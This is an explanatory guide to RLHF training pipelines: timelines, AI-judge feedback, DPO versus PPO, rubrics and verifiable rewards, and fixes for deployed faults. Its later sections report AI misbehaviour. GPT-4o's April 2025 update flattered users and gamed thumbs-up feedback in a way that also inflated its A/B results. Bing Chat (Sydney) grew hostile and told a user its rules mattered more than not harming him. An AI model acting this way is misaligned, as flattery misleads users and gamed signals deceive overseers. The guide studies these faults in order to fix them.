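A first run is likely to take weeks when the goal is a general assistant trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons. For a team that still has to find a vendor and build its software, two or three months is more realistic. But a narrow change in style may need only 5,000 comparisons, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues, and a team that already has labellers and working code could finish the run in about two weeks.

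A team can start training before it has all 50,000 comparisons. If it trains on the first week's 9,600, it can have a first policy after 51 days instead of 72. That policy will probably be weaker than one trained on the full dataset, but training it will expose faults in the code and the instructions while there is still time to correct them. The first policy can also write the responses for later batches.

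At eight working days, a later round is slightly slower than Anthropic's weekly updates. The team can reach a weekly pace by overlapping the steps, with labellers comparing responses from one version while the next version trains. The comparisons are then always about one version behind, which is usually acceptable if the versions are similar.

Evaluation can overlap with labelling too. Meta used both its newest model and the previous one to write responses for the next batch, so labellers' choices showed whether the new version was better without a separate test. Between human evaluations, the researchers judged new versions mainly by their latest reward model's scores, which was faster and cheaper. They also checked the results with another reward model trained on public data, in case the scores had stopped matching people's preferences, and saw no sign that they had.

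That shortcut is risky without regular human checks. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model significantly overestimated how much labellers would prefer each later version. Much of the error arose because the prompts in the automatic test differed from the conversations labellers had with the models.

Fast rounds can also make a model worse at something the team isn't measuring. Meta trained V3 only on responses from V2, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. The researchers noticed this by reading its responses. They then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data, which they say solved the problem, although they give no figures. A small, fixed set of tests of existing skills would make such losses easier to catch.

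A version good enough to show labellers may still need much more testing before release. Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and election fraud, try to provoke harmful responses, and it repeated these tests over several months.

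## Faster substitutes for parts of the pipeline

Arranging a vendor, calibrating labellers and collecting comparisons take 46 working days in the 72-day schedule for a first run. Training the reward model and the policy takes another 13. Each method below removes all or most of one of these steps, and a team can combine several.

### AI feedback instead of labellers

With AI feedback, a language model called the judge makes the comparisons instead of people. The judge receives a prompt, two responses marked A and B, and written criteria, and returns the letter of the better response. With early judges, teams compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens "A" and "B". Lambert notes that judges now more often explain their reasoning before they choose. The team then uses the comparisons as if people had made them.

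A judge's choice can depend on which response comes first. Suppose a judge picks a certain response 80% of the time when it is shown first and 40% of the time when it is shown second. A team that asked only with that response first would see a strong preference, but averaging the two orders gives 60%, a mild one. The remedy that takes the fewest queries is to ask once in each order and discard the pair if the judge's choice changes. Banerjee and colleagues asked 32 times per pair, shuffling the order each time, and took the majority choice.

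In their data, a single vote matched the majority 91.9% of the time for helpfulness and 88.1% for summaries. The judge was therefore consistent, but it could still be biased. If it favours long responses, for example, it will favour them in all 32 votes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons have high noise and low bias, while AI comparisons have low noise and high bias. Collecting more comparisons averages out noise but leaves bias unchanged. Judges also tend to favour text they generated themselves, so it is sensible to use a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the responses.

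If each of the judge's votes takes 5 seconds and 200 run at once, 50,000 comparisons with 32 votes each take about 11 hours, compared with 5.2 weeks for 40 labellers. The team still has to collect prompts, write criteria and label a few hundred pairs itself to check the judge.

**Constitutional AI**, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives the judge written principles about, for example, whether an answer encourages violence or is truthful. Lambert calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF. In the first stage, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one principle and rewrites it, then repeats this with other principles. The team fine-tunes the model on the final versions. In the second stage, a judge compares two responses using a randomly chosen principle, and RLHF continues with those comparisons.

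To change the labelling policy, a team edits a sentence and runs the judge again, whereas human labellers would need new instructions and another calibration batch. But the judge still has to interpret each principle. When labellers interpret a vague rule differently, their disagreement alerts the team to the problem, while a single judge can misinterpret the rule the same way in every comparison.

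### Human and synthetic data on the same budget

To measure the value of synthetic comparisons' lower price, Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on either human or synthetic comparisons, matching the two datasets by cost instead of number. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then applied DPO.

For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote everything. It received a random persona for variety, wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and produced two candidate responses. Qwen-3-32B then judged them. A comparison cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, and about 99% of that paid for the 32 votes. For human comparisons, the researchers used their estimate of $1.30. The same money therefore bought very different amounts of data:

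| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

A language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in existing human test data. With synthetic data, the models came close to their best results for $200 to $400, and most of the improvement on summaries took only $100. At higher budgets, the models levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000.

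Models trained on human data hardly improved on helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, the three models trained on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 became competitive with those trained on synthetic data, and all except Olmo beat their best synthetic version. On summaries, human data did worse than synthetic data at every budget. Llama won 59% of comparisons after $13,000 of human data and 72% after at most $1,000 of synthetic data.

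Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data, nearly always gave worse results than the better source alone. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures won only 52% to 56%, below either source alone. Even the 99% split included a lot of synthetic data, because the remaining 1% bought about 12,700 synthetic comparisons for helpfulness or 6,700 for summaries, alongside 9,900 human ones. The result doesn't rule out other combinations, such as sending only the difficult comparisons to people.

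The study also found an easily measured warning sign of overtraining, the share of responses that stop mid-sentence. For Olmo, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell. A team can measure it at every checkpoint without a judge, but a steady rate does not rule out overtraining.

### How far to trust the budget result

An AI judge measured quality, so a model trained on another AI judge's choices may have had an advantage. Banerjee and colleagues checked gpt-oss-20b against two of the researchers on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 60% of the time. These figures are reassuring, but with 50 comparisons the margin of error is around 12 points. The synthetic models' helpfulness responses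 averaged 82 tokens, compared with 288 for the HelpSteer3 models, so they did not win by writing more.

The trends held for every assumed price from $1.00 to $1.60 per human comparison. At a vendor's price of $10, the 10,000 human comparisons would have cost $100,000, which strengthens the case for synthetic data. At 10 cents each, they would have cost $1,000, and human data would have been competitive on helpfulness. A lower price wouldn't have changed the order on summaries, because 10,000 human comparisons produced worse models than the synthetic data did.

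A bigger problem is that the two kinds of data differed in the text itself as well as in who judged it. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020 or earlier, while the synthetic ones came from a model released in 2024, so part of the advantage may come from better text. To isolate the effect of the judge, the researchers would have had to pay people to label the same synthetic pairs. The test responses for helpfulness also came from an older source, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and a recent model beating them is not very impressive.

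The small generator probably limited the synthetic results. Adding more data from one 8-billion-parameter model brought little new information, and a stronger generator might have improved the results further. All three trained models were also small, and the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The study is good evidence that a team with a few hundred dollars should buy AI comparisons, but much weaker evidence about what a developer of a leading model should do.

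Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI comparisons work about as well. Both can be true because a team training a 7-billion-parameter model can use a judge that is much more capable than the model, whereas a laboratory training the strongest model has no stronger judge to copy. Laboratories may also want finer control over a product's behaviour than benchmarks measure, though Lambert says nobody has studied whether human data provides it. Companies pay for human data, but this doesn't prove that it works, especially as they publish few of their comparisons. Lambert advises beginners to start with AI feedback and add human data as the project grows. He also cites research in which people labelled the difficult comparisons and a language model labelled the rest.

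### DPO instead of a reward model and reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model and without generating text during training.

The derivation starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, a high reward with a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible policy for that goal gives each response its starting probability times e^(r/β), divided by a number Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

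π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the starting model, as before. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x).

The reward can therefore be calculated from the policy, apart from Z(x), which nobody can compute because it is a sum over all possible responses. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

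loss = −log σ(β · ln(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − β · ln(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x))).

Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss would be the same if the chosen response's probability fell to a half and the rejected one's to an eighth, because only the ratio matters. Lambert explains that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster, and the lost probability may go to responses that nobody compared. This is called preference displacement, and it is one possible reason DPO sometimes does worse than reinforcement learning.

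DPO's main advantage is simplicity. By the rule of thumb used for PPO, a 7-billion-parameter policy and its frozen starting model need about 126 GB of memory, half of what PPO needs. A team can also calculate the starting model's probabilities once, before training, and then unload that model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times that of simpler methods. But labelling takes just as long with DPO, so DPO can save only part of the 13 days that the 72-day schedule allows for the reward model and reinforcement learning.

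A team that already has a reward model but no reinforcement learning code can use rejection sampling. Meta used it for most of the Llama 2 project. Lambert says successful versions sample 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt and fine-tune on the best.

### DPO compared with PPO and other reinforcement learning

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reported results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning. It left open whether DPO also suffers from over-optimisation. In most later comparisons, PPO did slightly better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites one study in which PPO beat DPO by 2.5%, while better preference data improved results by 8%.

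*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared PPO and DPO on eight kinds of task, and which scored higher depended on the starting model. Starting from SmolLM-3B, PPO averaged 4.94 and DPO 4.70. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B, DPO averaged 6.45 and PPO 6.23. SmolLM-3B itself averaged 4.84 before either algorithm was applied, slightly above its DPO version, so checking whether either algorithm helped may matter more than choosing between them.

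Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, made a more controlled comparison, with about 240 training runs that used the same code and model family. Li measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion, DPO reached 83.9% and SFT 76.4%, barely above the starting model's 75.8%. Li did not run reinforcement learning at that size.

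Li also tested 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than the original. One version, SimPO, averages the log-probabilities over the tokens of a response and doesn't use the starting model as a reference. Among the methods that learn from comparisons, it ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most teams, which looks risky for small models.

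On a harder mathematics test, however, the five methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of one another, and on general tests within 0.47 points. Much of the difference on GSM8K seems to come from whether the model writes its answer in the expected format. The comparisons also came from answers to mathematics problems instead of human preferences, so they provide little evidence about tone or helpfulness.

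Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, suggest that fresh responses matter more than the algorithm. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline DPO, using comparisons of responses the model had written before training began. For other versions, the current policy wrote new responses during training, either at every update or after several, and a reward model or an answer checker picked the better and worse ones.

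| Training | AlpacaEval (user requests) | Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new policy every 10 updates | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| DPO, new policy every update | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 58.1 |

Refreshing the responses added about 30 points on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judged with a correction for length. That gain was far larger than the difference between DPO and GRPO, which isn't consistent, since GRPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge (54.3 to 50.4).

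Updating the response-writing policy every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating it at every step, and it is easier to run because the policy can generate many responses in parallel. But DPO with fresh responses needs a reward model or another automatic judge, and software that generates text during training, so it loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports the opposite order. On a mathematics test, DPO reached 78% with 7,500 training examples, while GRPO fell from 70% with 500 examples to 48% with 7,500. The paper attributes the drop to GRPO learning nothing from a problem when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. That could explain why progress stops, but it doesn't obviously explain a 22-point fall in accuracy, so the training settings may also have been at fault.

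For offline DPO, the responses in the data deserve more attention than the loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen responses has the largest effect and the quality of the rejected ones matters less. Lambert describes a related approach called delta learning, in which the model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. These pairs need hardly any judging because the larger model's response is nearly always better.

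### Ready-made reward models and public comparisons

For user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues downloaded the open reward model Athene-RM-8B instead of training one, and they took their training prompts from a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. All the AlpacaEval gains in the table came from that reward model. A team that does this skips the vendor, calibration, labelling and reward-model training, which together take 49 of the 72 days.

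Public comparison datasets save slightly less time, because the team still has to train a reward model on them. But the team can choose which model to start from, which Malik and colleagues found safer than using someone else's reward model. Some of the datasets have permissive licences. HelpSteer3 requires only attribution, and Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summary comparisons use the MIT licence.

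Public data can also make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), and all three ended up worse than before training. SHP counts one Reddit comment as better than another if it got a higher score despite appearing later, and nobody was asked which was more helpful. Votes also reward jokes, visibility and the customs of a forum, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

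A smaller dataset can work better than a larger one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes UltraMix, a selection from several public datasets that gave better results with DPO than larger individual datasets. The selection relied on quality scores for each comparison instead of the original labels.

Public preference data is most likely to fit when the labellers judged similar requests, in the same language, by criteria the team would also choose. A general writing assistant meets these conditions fairly well, but a tutor for children does not, because the team may want it to give a hint, whereas labellers for a general chatbot probably preferred the complete answer. Training the tutor to match those preferences would make it worse, even if the reward model scored well on every public benchmark.

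A team can find this out in a few days. The team samples two responses from its SFT model for each of 300 of its own prompts. Two team members independently pick the better response in each pair under the product's rules, which takes each of them about 25 hours at five minutes per pair. They then check how often the reward model's rankings match each person's choices. If the rankings match about as often as the two people's choices match each other, the reward model fits well enough for a trial with best-of-N sampling. If they match much less often, the mismatched pairs are worth reading, since they may all come from one kind of request.

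A directed test is even faster. For the tutor, the team writes 50 pairs in which one response gives a correct hint and the other gives the full solution. If the reward model scores the solution higher in most pairs, the team knows to collect comparisons of this kind itself and can still use public data for the rest. The team can also use the same 300 comparisons to test public datasets, by training a small reward model on each dataset and measuring which model agrees with the team most often.

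### Rubrics instead of comparisons

A rubric lists the criteria for a good response to a particular prompt, and a judge checks the response against each one. The reward is the sum of the points for the criteria the response meets. Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 4 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 1 for plain language, and it subtracts 2 for recommending butter. A response that recommends cool running water in plain language but doesn't explain when to see a doctor gets 6 points out of 10. If it also recommends butter, it gets 4.

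Teams usually have a language model write the rubrics. Lambert reproduces a prompt for science questions that asks for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. The model also receives a reference answer to base the criteria on. Writing a separate rubric for every prompt adds to the cost, but the team needs no labellers, and changing a criterion takes minutes.

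Rubrics don't remove all judgement. In one of Lambert's examples, a prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It is easy to check that the response names exactly five, but the judge still has to decide whether it conveys a sense of mystery, which is a matter of taste.

The policy also gets no reward for anything the rubric leaves out. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run, the rubric score kept rising after an independent quality score began to fall. A team that uses rubrics therefore needs a separate test of quality and a criterion for stopping early. According to Lambert, training with rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factuality, so the method is worth trying despite this risk.

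### Reward models that reason before scoring

Unlike an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number, a generative reward model writes a critique of the responses and then gives its verdict. A team can prompt a general language model to do this without any training comparisons, or train one to do it better. The criteria are part of the prompt, so the team can change them without collecting new labels, and people can check the critique.

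Banerjee and colleagues paid about $0.0003 per vote from their 32-billion-parameter judge. At that price, judging 256,000 responses once, the number OpenAI used for a PPO run, would cost about $80. The delay is a bigger problem than the cost, because the judge has to write hundreds of tokens before the policy can learn from a response.

A model's critique doesn't always support its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared models' critiques with those written by HelpSteer3's labellers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The figures may be too high, since a critique can be sound even if it makes a different point from the labeller's.

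This is partly because such models are usually rewarded only for choosing correctly. With two options, a model that guesses is right half the time, so training often rewards bad reasoning. Adding a reward for critiques that match the labellers' main points made the reward models more accurate on unseen comparisons.

Human critiques also helped a language model check other critiques. On 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound or flawed 49% of the time on its own, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with the main points of a human one. The test was very small, but it suggests that a few written explanations from people can be more useful than their number implies. Labellers who already write a sentence or two to justify each choice, as Nvidia's did, provide these explanations with little extra work.

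### Verifiable rewards where an answer can be checked

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks a final answer or runs the model's code against tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this as a rubric with a single criterion, which is either met or not. This kind of reward needs no labeller, reward model or judge, and the policy can't raise it by sounding confident.

The check still takes some care to build. Lanchantin and colleagues used software that recognises 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. They removed proofs, which are hard to check automatically, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess. They also removed synthetic problems, whose reference answers might be wrong. This left about 261,000 problems. Training on them with GRPO raised accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 58.1% without any human preference data.

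At any point in training, many problems provide no signal because the policy solves them in every attempt or in none, which makes all the rewards equal. In the runs that combined mathematics with user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues expected to skip about half of the mathematics problems in each batch for this reason. A team therefore needs problems of the right difficulty for its model, and harder ones as the model improves.

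Verifiable rewards remove the wait for human labels, but training can still take weeks of GPU time. The online edition of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, reports that DeepSeek R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. The same stage for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, released in November 2025, took four weeks on 200 GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the Olmo run would cost about $336,000, more than five times as much as 50,000 crowdworker comparisons. Both are large runs that teach a model to reason at length, and a small team can stop much earlier.

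*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the method depends on there being a correct answer. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but not that a colleague could read it. Even in mathematics, a correct answer can follow from wrong steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise such steps. It also describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. Lanchantin and colleagues, who used a reward model instead of rubrics, similarly found that training on both kinds of task gave better results on user requests than training on user requests alone.

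### The substitutes side by side

The days in the table refer to the 72-day schedule, so they are estimates for a small team that does one step at a time.

| Substitute | What it removes | Time or money saved | What is lost or still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Human labelling | Most of 46 days; $0.01 to $0.02 per comparison instead of $1.30 or more | The judge's biases affect every label; people still have to check it |
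| Offline DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Part of 13 days; half the memory of PPO | Still needs comparisons; no fresh responses during training |
| Public comparisons | Collecting comparisons | Up to 46 days and the labelling bill | Other people's criteria, and responses from other models |
| Ready-made reward model | Collection and reward-model training | Up to 49 days | May not suit the policy or the product |
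| Rubrics | Comparisons, replaced by written criteria | Most of the labelling time; criteria can change in minutes | No credit for anything the rubric omits; still needs a judge |
| Generative reward model | Some or all training comparisons | New criteria need only a new prompt | Slower scoring; right choices for wrong reasons |
| Verifiable rewards | Labellers, reward model and judge | All labelling for tasks with checkable answers | Nothing on tone or taste; long runs can take weeks |

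## What can be changed in a day, a week or two months

A team that discovers a fault in a released model rarely has 72 working days to correct it, so the choice of fix depends on the deadline. For example, an assistant might flatter its users by calling a weak business plan brilliant or agreeing with their false beliefs, which AI developers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that responses look better without being better.

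### A test to run before and after each fix

The team needs one test for all the fixes, or it can't compare them. It can adapt the opposite-opinions test for labellers by writing 400 factual questions in two versions, one in which the user states the correct answer as an opinion and one in which the user states a wrong answer. The score is how often the assistant agrees with users who are right minus how often it agrees with users who are wrong. An assistant that always agrees and one that always disagrees both score 0. Some invented results show why both rates matter:

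| Assistant | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 99% | 45% | 54 |
| After a good fix | 97% | 10% | 87 |
| After a fix that overcorrects | 60% | 5% | 55 |

A team that looked only at the users who were wrong would choose the last assistant, which is hardly better than the first.

The team needs a different test for praise of someone's work, because there is often no correct answer. They can submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and ask for a mark out of 10. The marks should be about the same. Neither test would detect an assistant encouraging someone to send an angry message to their boss, so people also have to read some conversations.

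### Within a day

The fastest fix is a new system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation. An instruction to point out errors and avoid empty praise takes effect within minutes. It can help even with subjects the team never considered, because the model applies it to whatever the user brings up. But the prompt doesn't undo the training that made flattery likely, and the instruction may lose influence in a long conversation or when a user asks for encouragement. The model may also take it too literally and criticise good work. The team can try ten wordings on half of the test questions, then check the best one on the other half to see whether it works on questions that weren't used to choose it.

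Limiting conversation length helps only if the fault gets worse as the conversation goes on. If the assistant praises a bad plan in its first reply, a five-turn limit would not prevent that. Scoring replies at turns 1, 5 and 20 would show whether a limit is worth imposing.

Another option is a filter, a second model that checks each response and blocks those it flags or has them regenerated. It can easily catch a phrase such as "What a brilliant question!", but it can't recognise undeserved praise without judging the work itself. When the fault is fairly rare, many of the flagged responses will also be acceptable. If 500 of 10,000 responses are flattering, a filter that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 400 flattering responses and 475 acceptable ones. The team should therefore read a sample of what the filter blocks as well as what it lets through.

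Restoring the previous model is the most dependable of these fixes, because the team already knows how that model behaves with real users. It works for every subject on which the old model behaved well, but it also removes the update's improvements, and it won't help if the old model was just as flattering. The team can check whether it was by running the same test on both versions before switching.

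### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used two of these fixes when an update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the later of the company's two accounts, gives the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
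| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the behaviour is unacceptable, and change the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. On Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

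Changing the prompt first was sensible because it could reduce the harm while the slower, more complete fix was under way. OpenAI says the new prompt mitigated much of the negative impact but gives no measurements. For less than a day, the prompt was also the only fix in place, so the episode is weak evidence of how well a prompt can control flattery.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good report on a service outage.

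According to the second account, ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

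A new signal can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply is ahead by 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two are level, and with equal weights the flattering reply is ahead by 0.25. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not given its own. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

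Users seem to dislike unflattering feedback. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, recalled that the company first considered letting users see and edit the profiles Bing kept of them. Willison quotes him as saying that people objected to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and Microsoft had to hide the profiles.

**Why the tests missed sycophancy.** OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings, which training had just pushed the model to increase. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, that flattery would also have improved its A/B results.

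Some expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over the testers' impressions. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, and that behaviour problems can block a release even when A/B test results are good.

### Bing Chat's limit on conversations

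Microsoft had almost the opposite problem in February 2023, when it released a chatbot in its search engine Bing to a limited group of users. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, sometimes became hostile. In *AI #1*, Zvi describes a user who had published the chatbot's rules on Twitter. The chatbot told him that those rules were more important than not harming him.

An earlier warning had appeared on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, when a user in India reported that a chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune couldn't confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, though they resembled the later ones.

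On 17 February 2023, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn was one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long conversations could confuse the model. It also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the limit had little effect on most people. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text so that the model could not continue from it.

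Parakhin called the limit "not the best way—just the fastest". The limit didn't change the model, so the fault could return in longer conversations. Microsoft raised the limit in small steps. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports an increase to six turns the following Tuesday, and Digital Trends (2023) reports an increase to ten on 8 March. Raising a limit gradually is a good way to find out whether other changes have worked, because each step exposes users to only slightly longer conversations. But Business Insider reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said some users were "really irritated" by the toned-down chatbot.

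A limit like this would help less with GPT-4o's flattery, which could appear in a single reply, whereas Bing's worst behaviour tended to develop over many turns.

### Within a week

In a week, the team can change the model itself, most simply by SFT on a few hundred new examples. Five people who each write four examples an hour can finish 300 in 15 hours. Each example needs a prompt that invites flattery and a reply that is honest without being harsh. About half of the prompts should come from users who are right or whose work is good. Otherwise the model may learn to disagree regardless of merit.

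The new tone will probably carry over to other subjects more easily than the judgement behind it. A model that can't tell a sound proof from a faulty one won't learn to from 300 examples, and may criticise both in the same polite way. To see how far the fix generalises, the team can train on essays, business plans and health questions, then test on code and legal letters. If flattery falls only in the subjects used for training, the team needs examples from a wider range of subjects. It also has to repeat its ordinary tests, in case training on the small dataset has damaged other skills.

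The other one-week option is to have a language model label comparisons and to train on them with DPO. At one or two cents each, 10,000 comparisons cost $100 to $200. They cover many more situations than 300 written examples, and each one also contains a response to avoid.

The judge may also favor flattering replies, because its own training probably included human preferences. One remedy is to hide the user's opinion from it. If a user says they are sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and asks for confirmation, the judge is given only the two replies and a neutral question about whether the wall is visible, which makes it less likely to side with the user. This doesn't work for emotional support, where a good reply depends on what the person feels.

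An instruction to prefer candid criticism can also produce an assistant that finds fault with everything, so two team members should check the judge's choices on 100 pairs before training starts. The team should use people or a different judge to test the trained model.

### Within two months

Two months contain about 42 working days, so the 72-day first run doesn't fit. A team that already has labellers and working code can do much more:

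| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the labelling instructions | 5 |
| Calibrate the labellers again | 5 |
| Collect 10,000 comparisons with 40 labellers | 5 |
| Train the reward model, train the policy and evaluate it | 4 |
| Repeat the round with 5,000 comparisons of the new policy's responses | 8 |
| **Total** | **27** |

The first two figures are assumptions, and the others follow from the labelling schedule and the estimates for a later round. The remaining 15 working days leave three weeks for a limited release.

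This fix should generalise furthest, because the policy generates its own responses to thousands of prompts and the reward model can penalise forms of flattery that nobody thought to write an example of. But the fix works only if the new instructions get labellers to check facts and reward honest corrections, and if most of the comparisons come from other people's conversations.

The training can still fail through over-optimisation, or because other reward signals outweigh the new comparisons, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. The team therefore has to test the policy trained with the full mix of signals, not just the new reward model. It can repeat the flattery test and ask users in the limited release whether the advice they received was good, a few weeks after they received it. Users who liked being told that their business plan was brilliant may have changed their minds by then.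 After the rollback, OpenAI said it was revising how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Whether Bing Chat went without full RLHF

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, conjectured that Microsoft released Bing Chat without full RLHF because it had no time to set it up. In a comment on Evan Hubinger's LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, he suggested that Microsoft had quickly fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4 from OpenAI on example conversations, with little or no training on human preferences.

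Branwen first argued that the time between the launches of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, less than two and a half months, was too short to build an RLHF pipeline and connect it to a search engine. The gap was a little over 50 working days. The first-run schedule takes 72, or 49 for a company with its own labellers and tested settings, so the claim is plausible but not certain. Branwen also acknowledged that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described seeing the model in the summer of 2022, which would have left about six months. The timing matters only if OpenAI, which already had a pipeline, didn't do the training for Microsoft.

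Bing Chat's behaviour also hints that it may have been trained without RLHF. It often repeated itself, and once a conversation turned hostile it tended to stay hostile, whereas ChatGPT usually returned to its normal manner. A model trained only by imitation might well continue a quarrel, because that is the most likely next text. But Parakhin said at the time that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what, so it carried on the argument instead of answering. That could happen with or without RLHF.

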